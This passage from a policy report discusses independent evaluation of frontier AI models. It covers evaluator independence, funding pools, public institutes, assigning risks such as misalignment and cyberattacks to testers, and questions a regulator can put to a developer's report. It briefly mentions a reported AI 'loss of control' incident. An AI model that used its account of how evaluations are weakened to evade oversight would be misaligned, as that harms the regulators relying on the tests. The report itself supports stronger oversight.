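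A small regulator in the EU should send its questions about a model to the AI Office before paying for a test. A regulator outside the EU depends on its general powers to demand documents and on whatever the developer will agree to.

Lawsuits can also provide evidence because they can force a company to hand over internal records, but they take years and usually start after the harm. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

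### Who should choose the evaluator, and who should pay

#### Developers hire their own

The developer usually hires the outside evaluator itself. This lets it give access quickly, pick people who understand its systems, pay them without a new tax or law, and act on the findings at once.

An evaluator hired by the company it assesses may not be independent. At a 2024 workshop, Rumman Chowdhury of the non-profit Humane Intelligence criticised the practice in which companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024). Hiring an outside evaluator helps only if the company cannot replace a strict one with a lenient one.

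Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares this risk to bond rating before the 2008 financial crisis. Bond sellers paid the agencies that rated their bonds and could in effect shop around for the rating they wanted. Many of the bonds turned out to be much riskier than their ratings indicated.

Hiring several evaluators and publishing only the most favourable report distorts the result even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model has a serious fault that any competent evaluator has a 70% chance of finding. A developer that hires one evaluator has a 30% chance of getting a clean report. If it hires three who work independently, the chance that at least one misses the fault is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, and the developer can publish that report alone. If all three must publish, the chance that readers learn of the fault is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%.

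The same three evaluators can therefore make the public evidence much worse or much better, depending on who controls publication. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 asking for several groups to have the same access to each company as its own safety staff, along with full editorial control.

The comparison with rating agencies is imperfect. An evaluator with donors can afford to lose a contract more easily than a rating agency could. But a rating agency that lost a client could still study the client's public accounts, whereas an evaluator that loses its access cannot see unreleased models at all. METR's $71 million makes it less dependent on developers' money, but it still needs their permission to examine those models.

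Some contracts also let a developer block the publication of confidential information, The Indian Express reports, citing a contract seen by Reuters. According to the same report, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October 2026, but Anthropic had softened its position by 8 October. Anthropic objected that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

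#### A pooled fund or levy

Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pay into a common pool that funds evaluators. Anthropic has endorsed the idea. With such a pool, a developer could not withhold fees from a strict evaluator, provided someone else also chose the evaluator.

The cost looks manageable. A team of six evaluators at each of five companies would cost about $9 million a year in labour, at $300,000 a person. Computing, security and management could easily double that, but the total would still be small compared with what these companies spend on building models.

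A fund takes the evaluators' fee out of companies' control, but companies could still refuse access to an evaluator that the fund has chosen. A levy therefore needs a law, or at least a binding agreement, that obliges companies to accept the evaluators. It also needs a governing board on which the companies do not have a majority.

Small regulators could pool their budgets. Ten regulators with $84,570 each would have $845,700, enough for one assessment on the scale of Apollo's and some computing. They would have to agree on which model to assess and which questions to ask, and that may be harder than finding the money.

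#### Public institutes

A government institute is the natural choice when a test requires classified knowledge. It does not depend on developers for its income, and it can share its findings with other parts of government without a dispute over publication. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent shows that government staff can find faults the developer missed.

But that work depended on a voluntary agreement with OpenAI, so an institute can need the developer's goodwill as much as a non-profit does. A government that wants its country's AI companies to grow may not welcome a damaging report about them. Institutes also have to compete for staff with companies that can pay far more.

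#### A division of labour by risk

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (2025), a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, says the choice of evaluator can differ from risk to risk. It distinguishes four arrangements: governments develop a test themselves, work with contractors, fund third parties through grants, or leave the work to AI companies.

This approach seems the most sensible, because no single kind of evaluator does well on independence, skill and cost for every risk:

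| Risk or question | Best placed to test | Who should pay | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | A public institute with cleared specialists | The state, perhaps through a levy | Few specialists, and secret results |
| Misalignment in unreleased models | An embedded independent team | A pooled fund | The developer controls access |
| Cyberattacks | A public institute or a specialist company | The state or a pooled fund | Containing the agent |
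| Bias, and harm to particular groups of users | Universities and charities that know those groups | Grants | Access to data on real use |
| Wrong answers about local services | The institution that uses the application | The institution | Staff time |

Developers would still run their own tests in every case, since they can find and fix faults earliest, but their results shouldn't be the only evidence.

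Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a legal requirement. Evaluators may then find it harder to win the cooperation that leads to deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan worries instead about companies volunteering for tests for show, and argues that strict legal requirements can prevent this. A law could reduce both risks by giving evaluators a right of access and leaving them free to decide what to look for.

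### Before relying on someone else's report

An institution that commissions its own evaluation can settle most problems in the contract. It should agree to pay regardless of the result, and require the evaluator to disclose other clients and investments. The contract should entitle the institution to the full logs and state who can publish what, and when. Developers often want time to fix a fault before publication, which is reasonable for a security flaw if the contract sets a deadline.

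An auditor who relies on another evaluator's report should name that report and state its limits in the opinion, so that readers don't assume the auditor repeated the tests.

Someone reading another party's report has to ask about these points afterwards. Suppose the developer responds to the hypothetical regulator with an outside evaluator's report finding that the new model is below the company's danger thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks. The middle column gives invented but plausible answers.

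| Question | Answer in this case | What the regulator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Which claim did the evaluators test? | Whether the model answers dangerous questions | Treat the claim about practical help with biological weapons as unproven |
| Which version did they test, and were its safeguards on? | An earlier version, with safeguards on | Ask for access to the final version with its safeguards off, and run the short hacking tasks on it |
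| Who did the work? | Four machine-learning researchers and no biologist | Have its own two biology specialists review the evidence |
| How hard did they try? | Three attempts at each long attack, all failures | Note that the true success rate could be as high as 63%, and run ten attempts |
| What did they ask for and not get? | Records from training | Demand the records, or a written reason for the refusal |
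| Who chose and paid them, and who approved the text? | The developer, in each case | Interview the evaluators without the developer present |
| What did the redactions remove? | Some evidence behind the conclusion on cyberattacks | Demand the unredacted version in confidence |
| Did the developer commission other evaluations? | The report does not mention any | Require a complete list, including unfinished ones |
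| Can anybody repeat the tests? | Yes, the developer has the full logs | Rerun a random sample |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, is a good model for handling redactions. It opens with a statement that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. The regulator could ask the evaluators to sign a similar statement, and if they can't, it will know that the missing passages matter.

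A private interview with the evaluators may be the cheapest useful step a regulator can take, since an hour costs almost nothing. The evaluators can explain which result worried them most or which test they would have run with another month. A confidentiality agreement may stop them from answering, so the regulator should first ask the developer to release them from it in writing.

With these answers, the regulator can spend its budget on the gaps. If a random sample of the logs checks out, it does not need to repeat the question-and-answer tests. That saves up to $1,700, which is better spent on the long attack scenarios. If the developer also refuses to provide the unredacted version or the list of other evaluations, the regulator should give the report no more weight than the developer's own table of scores.
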